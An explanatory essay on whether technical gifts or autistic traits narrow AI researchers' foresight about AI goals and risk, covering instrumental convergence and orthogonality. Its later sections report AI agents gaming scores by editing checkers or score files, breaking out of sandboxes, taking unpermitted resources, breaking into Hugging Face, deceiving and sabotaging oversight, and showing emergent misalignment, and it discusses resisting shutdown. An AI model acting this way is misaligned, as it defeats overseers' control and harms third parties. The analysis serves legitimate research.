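# The "idiot savant" hypothesis: whether technical gifts narrow the imagination about AI's goals and risks

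## What the hypothesis says

The "idiot savant" hypothesis is the claim that the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have narrow technical gifts, and that this narrowness makes them poor at anticipating what an advanced AI might pursue and what harm might follow. It is meant to explain why computer scientists disagree about the risk. Some think that AI systems more capable than humans could end up pursuing goals nobody intended, possibly causing human extinction. Others, with the same training and access to the machines, find the worry far-fetched. If the hypothesis is right, the second group's lack of worry is weak evidence of safety, because being good at building a system is different from being good at foreseeing its behaviour, and may even make a person worse at it.

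No standard paper or book sets out the hypothesis under this informal name, and people who believe something like it tend to mention it in passing. David Krueger made one such remark in *Facing AI Extinction*, a 2023 comment piece for New Scientist, where he wrote that AI researchers are "often ignorant of arguments for AI x-risk" (the risk of human extinction). He based this on his own ten years in AI, not on a survey. He attributed the ignorance to the field's history rather than to a lack of imagination. By 2012, he argued, several waves of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, he thought, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science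 fiction.

So Krueger supports the observation behind the hypothesis but explains it differently. A researcher who hasn't encountered an argument can read it in an afternoon, while one who can't picture what it describes has a harder problem. Krueger's own history fits the first case better, although he already knew the arguments that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown. He set them aside because he assumed that other researchers had good reasons not to worry, and a person with a vivid imagination can defer to others in the same way.

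A more psychological form of the idea appears in online discussion of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Some participants argue that programmers often misjudge what non-technical users want, and that aligning an AI is the same problem on a far larger scale. They add that the traits that draw people to technical systems, which they identify with autism, may limit their ability to model typical human minds. Others reply that autistic people get more practice than anyone at deliberately working out how strangers think, because they live among minds unlike their own. Neither side offers measurements of AI engineers. Even if engineers do misread humans, it would take a further argument to show that they also misread machines.

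### Where the term comes from

"Idiot savant" began as a medical label. Dawson (2012), in *The Idiot Savant Story*, traced it to an 1870 paper by Édouard Séguin, a French physician who had emigrated to the United States, and Straus (2014), in *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants*, knows of no earlier use. The usual account, repeated in Darold Treffert's widely read review *The Savant Syndrome* (2009), is almost certainly wrong in saying that the London physician J. Langdon Down coined the term in lectures of 1887. Down's book of those lectures, *On Some of the Mental Affections of Childhood and Youth*, describes a class of cases for which the term "has been given", which is how one reports an existing name. Dawson also noted that the Oxford English Dictionary quotes Séguin but not Down.

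Séguin described the idiot savant's condition as "the useless protrusion of a single faculty, accompanied by a woeful general impotence". George Grabham, who took up the term in the British Medical Journal in 1875, rejected Séguin's view that such people came almost entirely from wealthy families, but he too wrote of faculties developed "perhaps to the detriment of the rest". The modern hypothesis borrows this picture, in which one ability grows and the others suffer for it.

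Down's cases show what the label originally covered. One boy read Gibbon's history of the Roman Empire and could recite it from memory. While reading the third page, he had skipped a line, noticed, and gone back. Whenever he recited that page afterwards, he repeated the skip and the correction as if they were part of the text. Down called this "verbal adhesion". Another boy, aged about twelve, could multiply two three-figure numbers as fast as Down could write them, but could not tell Down his name after seeing and talking to him almost daily for two and a half years. A youth of seventeen could give the time to the minute although, as far as Down could tell, he did not understand a clock-face.

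Treffert proposed the replacement, "savant syndrome", in 1988, citing accuracy and dignity. Once doctors had IQ tests, "idiot" came to mean a person who scored below 25, and almost all known savants score above 40, so the old name was inaccurate as well as offensive. Down did not mean it to offend, since "idiot" was an accepted scientific word in 1887 (Treffert, 2014). "Autistic savant" would not work as a general name because Treffert estimates that only about half of savants are autistic and the rest have another developmental disability, or an injury or disease of the central nervous system. Straus objects to "savant syndrome" too, because he thinks it still treats a person as a bundle of deficits with one inexplicable exception. In his view, most of the people concerned are simply autistic people who are good at something because of their autism.

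Being a skilled engineer does not make someone a savant in the clinical sense. Savant syndrome is an exceptional skill alongside a developmental or intellectual disability, and the skill has to stand far above the person's general level of functioning. Treffert finds that the skills cluster in music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial work, always with a prodigious memory. Someone who designs neural networks, argues with colleagues, writes grant applications and manages a team may have few other interests, but does not show this contrast between one skill and general functioning. A diagnosis of autism would not be enough to make them a savant either, because most autistic people are not savants on any of the published figures. Treffert accepts a figure of about one in ten and mentions another researcher's estimate of one or two in 200, while *Savant Syndrome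 Has a Distinct Psychological Profile in Autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) cites a report of up to 37%. Some autistic engineers will be savants, but that is not evidence about engineers in general.

Even among savants, it is doubtful that talent weakens social understanding. Hughes and colleagues tested the theory that a lack of interest in the social world frees time and mental resources for practising a skill. If so, autistic savants should have weaker social and communication skills than other autistic people. The researchers gave questionnaires to 44 autistic adults who reported savant skills, 36 autistic adults without them and 31 adults with neither autism nor savant skills. The savants stood out for heightened sensory sensitivity, obsessional behaviour, technical and spatial ability, and a stronger drive to find rules in things. The researchers' conclusions do not include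 weaker social skill among the distinguishing traits. The participants were volunteers describing themselves, so the evidence is limited, but it does not support using savants as a model for engineers with a narrow outlook.

People also apply the term to AI systems. That is a separate claim, because it could be true or false however imaginative the systems' makers are. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's notion of "savant" AI, meaning systems that are superhuman in some applications and far below human ability in others. *The Idiot Savant AI Isn't an Idiot*, a LessWrong forum post, uses the term for an AI's motives. Its example is a paperclip factory whose owner asks for more efficiency and gets a plan to take over the country and devote its entire economy to making paperclips. If a human foreman proposed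 this, the owner would rightly conclude that the foreman was a fool and therefore no threat. A superintelligent AI, however, might understand perfectly well what the owner meant and follow its programming anyway.

### Two versions and two kinds of error

The hypothesis has two versions, each with a different cause for the narrowness. In the training version, the cause is specialised education and work. Spending years on one class of technical problem teaches people to see everything as that class of problem and leaves them little time for history, psychology or fiction. This could happen to anybody, and a broader education or a more mixed team might undo it. In the cognitive-style version, the cause is autism or autistic traits, which are said to be common among technical people. Here the narrowness comes before the career and helps explain why the person chose it, so a humanities course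 would be a poor remedy.

The second version, about cognitive style, depends on a link between autistic traits and weaker theory of mind, and on another between theory of mind and foresight about AI. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Autism is a developmental condition that involves difficulties in social communication, repetitive or routine behaviour, unusually narrow interests and atypical sensitivity to sights, sounds or touch. Many researchers now describe its strengths too, such as attention to detail. Autistic traits are milder or stronger forms of the same characteristics. Psychologists measure them on a continuous scale across the whole population, so a person can have many of them without a diagnosis.

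Both versions are about how likely and how serious a person judges a harm to be, not whether they are willing to risk it. Krueger remarks that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. Someone who knew those odds and deployed it anyway would be reckless or greedy, but their imagination would not be at fault. Reckless behaviour by AI companies is therefore poor evidence for the hypothesis unless other evidence shows that the people responsible failed to see the danger.

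"Misjudging the risk" also covers two mistakes that can occur separately: underestimating the probability or the damage, and misimagining the risk by fearing the wrong thing. Somebody who expects a machine to rebel out of hatred may name a high probability of disaster and still be wrong about where the disaster would come from. The more serious concern may be a system that has no feelings about people but gathers resources and resists shutdown because those things help with almost any goal (the argument known as instrumental convergence). Misimagining the risk can push an estimate up or down. The factory owner who reasons that an AI with such an absurd plan must be too stupid to carry it out feels safe because he is wrongly imagining the AI as a human foreman.

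### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the hypothesis needs all of the following:

1. AI researchers are unusually narrow in their training, or unusually high in autistic traits.
2. This weakens their imagination about other minds.
3. Imagination about other minds is what allows a person to foresee an AI's goals.
4. So AI researchers misjudge the risk.

The last premise is also a conclusion, but it belongs on the list because it could be true when the others are false. Researchers might misjudge the risk because their salaries depend on it, or because they trust their own forecasts too much, so evidence of misjudgement alone would not support the hypothesis. The first three premises could also be true while researchers still judge the risk well, because they got their views from books, colleagues or formal argument instead of their own imaginations.

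The third premise, that a person who is good with minds will be good at predicting an artificial one, is the easiest to overlook because it sounds like common sense. But everyday skill with minds is skill with human minds, and the foreman example suggests that it can mislead. In the cognitive-style version, the first two premises also have a problem. The usual questionnaire for autistic traits, the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ), counts difficulty in imagining being someone else as one of the traits, so a high score already partly reflects the weakness that the second premise is supposed to derive from it.

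Nobody knows the true risk, so a survey can't directly show whether researchers underestimate it. Surveys can still be used to compare groups, and the two versions of the hypothesis predict different patterns.

If the training version is right, more specialised researchers should worry less about AI, or at least understand the arguments for worrying less well. Researchers who came to AI from biology or philosophy should understand them better than those who never left computer science, and a doctoral student might understand them better than a professor with twenty years on one family of algorithms. But Krueger's history of failed hype would also make older researchers more dismissive, because they lived through it, so a survey would have to measure breadth of education separately from age. It should also record what people have read. If the gap between narrow and broad researchers disappears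 among those who know the arguments, it is due to ignorance of the arguments rather than a lack of imagination.

If the cognitive-style version is right, specialisation should matter less and autistic traits more. Among researchers of the same age and training, those with more autistic traits should give lower estimates of the risk or describe it less accurately, and weaker theory of mind should account for the difference. The same pattern should appear among nurses and accountants, since the proposed mechanism doesn't depend on working in AI. Showing that AI researchers as a group have more autistic traits than the public and also worry less would not be enough, because the researchers with the most autistic traits could still be the ones who worry most.

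Either version needs a comparison with people who have no technical gifts. Clearer Thinking's *We Can't Mitigate AI Risks We've Never Imagined* (2023), a podcast episode, asks why the general populace suffers from a failure of imagination about AI safety. If the public has the same blind spot, or a worse one, technical talent is unlikely to be the cause. AI safety researchers are another useful comparison, because many of them have the same technical background as their less worried colleagues. A defender of the training version can answer that safety researchers specialise in the risk, but a defender of the cognitive-style version has to expect them to have fewer autistic traits or stronger theory of mind than other AI researchers, which a questionnaire could check.

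Most of these comparisons could use a single number, the probability a respondent gives to catastrophe. Testing for misimagining requires asking respondents what they think would happen and why, because two people who both answer 10% may be imagining different things, one a vengeful robot and the other an indifferent optimiser.

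## What kind of imagination foresees an AI's goals

The third premise is that foreseeing an AI's goals takes imagination about other minds. People have at least two ways of predicting an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. They can imagine themselves in its situation and notice what they feel inclined to do. Or they can work out which outcomes its choices favour and expect it to do whatever it can to bring them about. Economists predict firms in the second way, often without considering how the managers feel. The premise is plausible only if the first way works on AI, or if the second also depends on imagination about other minds.

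Putting yourself in another's place works best when the two minds are alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example of the method failing in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The covers of pulp science-fiction magazines used to show bug-eyed monsters carrying off beautiful women. The illustrators found the women attractive and gave the monsters the same desire, probably without any theory of why a giant insect would have it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same example in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and adds that an AI could be stranger than any alien. An alien would at least have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or offspring, but an AI need not care about any of them.

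Bostrom still thinks there are three ways to predict what an AI will pursue. If its designers manage to give it a particular goal, an observer can expect it to pursue that goal. If they copy the AI from a human brain, it may inherit human motives, and this is the only case in which empathy would help much with the prediction. If nobody knows the goal, an observer can ask which intermediate aims would serve almost any goal.

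### Instrumental convergence and orthogonality

Asking what would serve almost any goal leads to instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different final goals tend to share subgoals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, was a chess-playing robot.

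Suppose the robot's only goal is to win chess games, and it chooses whichever action it expects to serve that goal best. Suppose also that it understands a good deal about the world beyond the board, including its own hardware and the people who run it. It can rewrite its own software, and it has a strong reason to improve it, because a faster algorithm would help in every later game. But a careless change might also alter its goal, and a robot that came to prefer draughts would win less chess. That would be a disaster by the standard of its present goal, so it has a reason to protect the goal from modification. It also has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't win games while it is off. Finally, extra computers, energy and materials would help it play more or better chess. Its goal doesn't include the interests of the people who currently own those things, so their loss gives it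 no reason to refrain from taking them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if somebody unplugs it. An action that lowers the chance of unplugging by one percentage point then adds ten expected wins. Even without any fear of death, the robot will take that action unless doing so would lose it more than ten wins, for instance through time away from the board. But a robot whose only goal is to win today's game has almost no reason to care what happens tomorrow.

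Omohundro drew on economics to explain why he expected advanced systems to choose this consistently. Under the expected utility theorem, an agent can lose resources for nothing unless it acts as if it weighted the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picked the action with the highest total. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep spending money to travel in a circle. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find such weaknesses in itself and remove them. Bostrom is less sure, because removing inconsistencies takes effort, and an agent loses little by keeping them if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit them.

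Bostrom kept the main idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge. He points out that filing a tax return helps most people achieve their goals, but nobody would normally say that humans have a drive to do it.

Bostrom paired convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so an agent could have plenty of it and care only about the decimals of pi. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), gives the everyday example that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal in memory, and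 a highly intelligent one that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent. The thesis is only about what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist, which leaves open what goals engineers are likely to produce.

Together the two theses undercut the comforting thoughts that a very intelligent machine would be kind and that a machine with a harmless goal would be harmless, but they don't show how likely disaster is. Bostrom notes that an agent among equally powerful rivals may find that the drawbacks of expansion outweigh the benefits. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, adds that an AI that isn't certain to beat humanity also has less reason to fight rather than cooperate.

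None of this reasoning requires a feel for people. It starts with an objective, asks what would serve it and follows the consequences even when they look absurd. This is similar to looking for the unintended solution to a badly specified optimisation problem, which programmers and mathematicians practise a lot. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* warned that human understanding of machines had to keep pace with their performance. A person who found other people baffling (whether autistic people do is a separate question) could follow every step from the chess robot to the stolen computers. Surveys are needed to find out how many AI researchers have followed them.

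### An agent told to maximise a test score

Suppose an AI agent has to solve fifty programming problems. An automatic checker runs its solutions and writes a score from 0 to 100 to a file, and the agent's instruction is to maximise the score.

Someone who imagines being in that position will probably think of an exam. They would work through the problems and might be tempted to look for the answers if the problems were too hard, though shame or fear of getting caught might stop them. Once they had full marks, they would stop. It would hardly occur to them to open the file and type in "100", because they know the score is meant to measure how well they did, which a number they typed themselves wouldn't do.

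Someone reasoning from the objective starts with the number in the file. An AI can raise it by solving the problems, but also by finding out which cases the checker tries and writing code that handles only those, copying the answers, altering the checker, or editing the file. Similarly, if the goal of Omohundro's chess robot refers to an internal register that counts victories, the robot can increase the count without playing chess.

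An agent's capability also matters. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible* describes a robot whose reward is hearing its owner say thank you for a completed task. A weak robot may have to take out the rubbish to get this reward, while a strong one could hold the owner at gunpoint and demand the phrase a million times. Both have the same goal, so the weak robot's good behaviour is poor evidence of how the strong one would behave. An agent may also keep going after it has achieved its goal. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps checking them for as long as it has nothing better to do, because there is always some small chance of a mistake.

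Someone who empathizes with the agent will wrongly assume that it feels guilt and fatigue and shares our sense of what exams are for. But anyone who has sat an exam, or taught to one, knows that people chase marks at the expense of learning, and would rightly expect some cheating from the agent.

Reasoning from the objective also fails if the forecaster starts with the wrong one. The agent in the example might be pursuing the number in the file, or the programming ability that the number is meant to measure. It might also be pursuing neither, because training that rewards high scores may instil habits that earned those scores without making the agent care about the score itself. Omohundro thought the register problem would go away if designers defined the goal as what they wanted to happen in the world. Russell's related proposal is to have the machine treat the reward signal as evidence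 about what people want, so that it gains nothing by forcing someone to say thank you. A forecaster who mistakes one of these agents for another will predict the wrong behaviour even if their logic is sound.

The method also predicts too much. Taking over the data centre might slightly raise an AI's expected score on a ten-minute test, but the AI would have little time to do it, and honest work may be the easiest way to get a good mark. Bostrom concedes that an observer can use convergence to predict an AI's intermediate aims but not its specific actions.

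### Mistaking an AI for a person or for a machine

Anthropomorphism is attributing human motives or feelings to something that isn't human. Yudkowsky and Soares call the opposite error mechanomorphism, which is expecting an AI to behave like a stereotypical machine. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, they reject both errors, even in arguments whose conclusion they accept. They find it too human to imagine AIs turning on humanity because they resent working without pay, and too mechanical to imagine an AI wiping out humanity by ploughing on with its task like a runaway lawnmower, never knowing that anyone wanted something different. As with the paperclip factory's AI, the worry is that a capable system would know what its operators meant and not care.

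The mechanical picture has a more careful defence. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), by Responsible Intelligent Systems, a project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space that its designers defined. More computing power lets the program search that space more deeply, but it can't lead the program to steal electricity, because stealing electricity isn't a chess move. This is correct about ordinary chess programs, and it doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot only because he gave the robot a model of the wider world and ways of acting in it. Whether the test-taking agent can edit the file also depends largely on its access, so an engineer who knows its permissions can answer that question faster than a novelist can. If the agent can only hand in answers, it can't reach the file. If it has a command line on the computer that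 stores the file, editing the file becomes one of its available actions.

The chess champion Garry Kasparov, who was not an engineer, badly misjudged a machine. In 1989 he told an interviewer, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He meant that no program would surpass human intelligence, which for him included intuition and imagination. In February 1996 he was stunned when the IBM computer Deep Blue offered him a pawn for a long-term positional advantage, which he had thought no computer would do. He still won the match, and explained that he had figured out the program's priorities and avoided giving it any concrete goal to calculate towards, but he lost to it a year later.

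Kasparov won a match by reasoning from the program's priorities, but his sense of what a creative mind must be like misled him. Yudkowsky and Soares regard his scepticism as an indirect form of anthropomorphism, because he pictured a chess machine as a human player without the inspiration. Deep Blue found inspired-looking moves by searching through an enormous number of positions. Kasparov's mastery of how humans play chess may even have made it harder for him to picture another way of playing.

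### Whether the convergence argument projects human ambition

Some critics think the people who fear AI are the ones anthropomorphizing it. The psychologist Steven Pinker has written that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic*, likewise thinks that mostly male writers are projecting acquisitiveness and vengeance onto AI, and he doubts that any programmer would bother to include these traits. Torres (2017) quotes both men to rebut them in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. Russell quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has made a similar charge of projection.

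Russell answers that nobody has to build the instinct in, because a machine that can't achieve its objective while switched off has a reason to stay on, whether or not it feels anything. Torres compares the danger to construction workers destroying an ant colony without hating ants. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and agree that human emotions are parochial. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, they point out that humans investigate odd things partly for enjoyment, which they see no reason for an AI to adopt. But most goals are easier to achieve with more information, and an agent can estimate how useful a fact would be and look for it without feeling anything. By the same reasoning, an AI could acquire resources without greed.

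These replies counter the claim that convergence assumes human feelings. Pinker is also closer to Bostrom than he sounds, because in the same passage he calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself", which is more or less the orthogonality thesis. If Russell is right, Pinker's mistake is to treat the wish for control as another final goal that somebody would have to add. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a different objection. He thinks a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replies that the program might understand the effects of its actions perfectly well and not count them as problems.

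Pinker, who studies human minds, makes nearly the same objection as LeCun, who builds artificial ones. Pinker's expertise doesn't seem to have led him to any conclusion that LeCun didn't reach, though two people are too few to generalize from.

The replies don't rule out a subtler kind of projection. Even without vengeance or alpha-male psychology, the argument assumes a single agent that has a stable, far-reaching goal and considers every means of achieving it. That could describe an ambitious person without feelings. The argument would apply much less to a system that answers one request and stops, or that has many weak and inconsistent tendencies. Omohundro's language invites the suspicion of projection. He compared the chess robot to a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", and a press release, Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, quotes him asking readers to imagine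 unplugging "from the chess robot's point of view". The derivation doesn't need this language. It applies to any system that fits its description, and only observation can show how well real AI systems fit.

### What recent AI agents have done

Today's AI agents mostly run on large language models. Developers train these models to predict human-written text, then train them further to act as assistants. Some of the later training rewards success on tasks, and a common fault is reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing the intended task.

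METR assesses dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its work from March to June. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to. Overreaching included breaking out of their closed environments and acquiring resources they had no permission to use. That looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, since access and resources help with almost any hard task. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. The agents may have had no aims beyond the task, or they may have been unable to try, since METR also found them significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries.

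In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had earlier said the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August, METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer, as Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Someone who pictures a student cheating in an exam would naturally guess that the agents wanted to steal solutions, and that isn't far off. Reasoning from the objective comes closer, because the scorer determines what counts as a solution.

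A shared objective doesn't explain everything. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a reader noted that one agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part. Agents with the same objective should have made the same choice. Either method is also easy to fit to an incident afterwards, so a fairer test would need predictions written down beforehand.

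Bostrom wrote about inheritance with a copied brain in mind, but a language model also inherits something from the human writing it learns from. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda wants David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story, the model has to represent what each of them knows and intends. They argue that it learns in this way to simulate a vast range of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about the Assistant, much as a reader reasons about a character in a novel. They are more cautious about attributing beliefs and goals to the underlying network.

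On this account, a forecaster should ask what sort of person would give a particular response, and expect training on that response to make the Assistant more like that person. This would explain emergent misalignment, a result that surprised researchers. A model trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests may express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. A person who plants security holes in someone else's program is quite likely to be malicious in other ways, even though nothing about writing faulty code calls for world domination.

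The effect goes away when the prompts explicitly request insecure code, even though the training examples are otherwise the same. Someone who writes bad code on request is only being obliging. This is good evidence for the psychological explanation, because the researchers kept the behaviour the same and changed what it implied about the character. A forecaster who looked only at the code would have had no reason to expect a difference.

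It also helps to know what people have written. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* mentions that Claude once promised to bring snacks to Anthropic's staff in person and said it would be wearing a blazer and tie. In another case, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training encouraged this goal, and they think the model was drawing on familiar depictions of AI. Someone who had just read Bostrom might instead take the response as proof that AI systems acquire such goals. Here a person who knows the stories has an advantage over one who knows only the mathematics. This supports the training version of the hypothesis, according to which specialists have little time for fiction.

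Reward hacking may alter a model's character, though the size of the effect is unclear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to exploit flaws in its reward. As training went on, it deceived more about its use of tools and sabotaged oversight more often, while a comparison model did less of both. Yet all the models scored 0% for misalignment on the main test. In a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking, the only sign of wider change was more activity in an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) interprets related evidence as support for a broader shift in behaviour. Still, someone who reasoned only that people who cheat are bad people would have expected a score above 0% on the main test.

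Measurement can predict this kind of spread without any judgement of character. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models on questions with unsafe answers, for example about medicine. They then counted unsafe answers in that area and in areas that the training hadn't covered, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They converted each rate p into a probit score, z = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rate of 50% becomes 0 on this scale, and a rate of 84% becomes about 1. The scores fell close to a straight line:

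z(new area) ≈ α + β × z(trained area)

Roughly the same line fitted all five models. From medicine to do-it-yourself advice, it accounted for 97% of the variation. Predictions were less accurate for a model left out of the fit, with a median R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive flattery).

The slope β also depended on which part of the network the researchers trained. For spread from medical to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. So once a model had learned the medical behaviour well, less of it spread if only the late layers had been trained. The choice of layers made little difference for sycophancy. Even a deep understanding of dishonest doctors would not have revealed these results.

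The third premise is therefore partly right about current AI assistants and mostly wrong about the single-minded agents that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. A good judge of character would have had an advantage in predicting emergent misalignment, but not in choosing which layers to train. In *Persona vectors*, Anthropic calls its efforts to shape models' characters "more of an art than a science".

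Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. The network may only run the Assistant, as an operating system runs a program, in which case understanding the Assistant would help a forecaster a great deal. Or the network may have goals of its own and play the Assistant only when that serves them. Understanding the Assistant would then reveal little about those goals, and the forecaster would have to go back to working out what the training had rewarded.

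## Whether specialised training narrows the imagination

A person who reads novels and judges character well has some advantage in predicting today's AI assistants, so it would matter if a technical education made people worse at either. The suspicion that training can do this is over a century old. In *Trained Incapacity*, Erin Wais traces the phrase in her title to the economist Thorstein Veblen, who applied it to businessmen in 1914. Veblen thought that years of judging every transaction by the money it made had left them unable to see what industry as a whole needed. He thought their workmen were less affected because they spent less of the day thinking about money. Four years later he complained that business schools made students more effective within their specialty while "widening the candidate's field of ignorance".

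Veblen suspected that what businessmen did came less from incapacity than from "an habitual, and conventionally righteous disregard of other than pecuniary considerations". An outsider would have trouble telling a businessman who can't see what his decision will do to the town from one who sees it and disregards it.

The literary theorist Kenneth Burke extended the idea to everybody. He defined trained incapacity as the state in which "one's very abilities can function as blindnesses", and gave the example of chickens that have learned to come for food when a bell rings. If the farmer later rings it to punish them, they still come. Burke saw no need to suppose that the chickens are refusing to face reality, because they are only doing what they learned to do.

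In *The Expert and Educated Incapacity*, Herman Kahn, the founder of the Hudson Institute think tank, wrote of engineers and sociologists who can't understand certain issues that they would have understood without their training. He didn't object to the training, which society needs, but he considered this narrowing one of its drawbacks. His claim is stronger than the complaint that engineers have no time for history, because he thought training could take away an understanding the person would otherwise have had, not just leave them without new knowledge. Testing it requires a comparison with people who lack the training, or with the same people when their training isn't interfering.

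### Philip Agre's account from inside AI

Philip Agre earned a PhD in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1988, after years in its AI laboratory, and later became a social scientist. His *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997) describes a gap in his education and something closer to Kahn's incapacity. He had entered college early as a mathematics prodigy, and the college required few humanities courses. Halfway through his first year at MIT, he realised he knew little besides mathematics and computers, and took a year off to travel and read.

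When he came back he still couldn't find anything original to work on. Every topic seemed to lead naturally to a few technical solutions that somebody had already published. When he studied how a machine might learn a concept, for example, he kept concluding that all possible definitions form a lattice, a mathematical structure that orders them from general to specific, and that learning means moving around in it. He couldn't imagine concepts working in any other way. He couldn't look for ideas in non-technical fields either, because he couldn't read their literature above a popular level. His habit of trying to read every text as the description of a mechanism hindered him more than the vocabulary did.

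Agre blames much of this on how AI researchers used words. "Planning" had a narrow technical sense, in which a program puts together a series of steps and then executes them, but researchers also applied the word to any orderly or purposeful behaviour. If a critic said that people don't get through the day by following plans, researchers took this to mean that no coherent process lay behind what people do. They told critics to build a better program, since in the hacker culture of the laboratories, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had written about in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), a result meant a working system. But if someone did build a different kind of program, researchers would say that it too could be described as making plans, and so was nothing new. Agre also often heard colleagues call philosophy a failed project and the social sciences sterile, which gave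 them little reason to read either.

Agre began to move away from his technical habits of thought by writing down small episodes from his daily life in great detail, such as cutlery slipping into the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes. He did this for a couple of years and made up names for the patterns. The more he noticed, the less his life resembled the theories he had learned. He looked for words to describe this in the work of the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, but found both impenetrable until he stopped translating them into mechanisms. Michel Foucault's *The Archaeology of Knowledge* was another breakthrough. Agre could follow it because its structuralism was close enough to his technical habits, and he then used it to examine those habits.

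Agre never entirely escaped the field's assumptions. Pengi, a program that his fellow student David Chapman wrote with some help from him, played a video game by improvising instead of planning. Agre later realised that it still represented its world from above, like a diagram in an AI paper, which was an assumption he had meant to abandon. He came to recommend what his essay calls a "split identity", with one foot in design and the other in criticism of the field's assumptions. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, reads the proposal as a call for AI researchers to treat their subject as a kind of mathematized philosophy, shaped by metaphors that could have been different.

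This is one man's recollection, and Agre was unusual in how early he specialised and how far he later moved from the field. He believed that his difficulty in reading was characteristic of AI and probably of other technical fields, but he didn't survey anyone. Funding for his technical work also helped him leave AI. A foundation that supported military research paid for his first five years as a graduate student, and he spent many months of funded time studying philosophy and literary theory alongside his technical work.

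Agre couldn't picture human life without plans, but it isn't obvious that this would make someone bad at foreseeing an AI's goals. A researcher who sees plans everywhere should easily follow the reasoning about Omohundro's chess robot, but might do worse with a language model that behaves like a character in a story. Agre's testimony therefore supports the claim that technical training can narrow the imagination, but the narrowing he describes could lead someone to overestimate some dangers from AI and overlook others.

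### Chess players who miss the shorter win

In the laboratory, psychologists have produced a small-scale version of Agre's trouble with the lattice. In what they call the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution keeps someone from finding a better one. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* translates the German word as "attitude".

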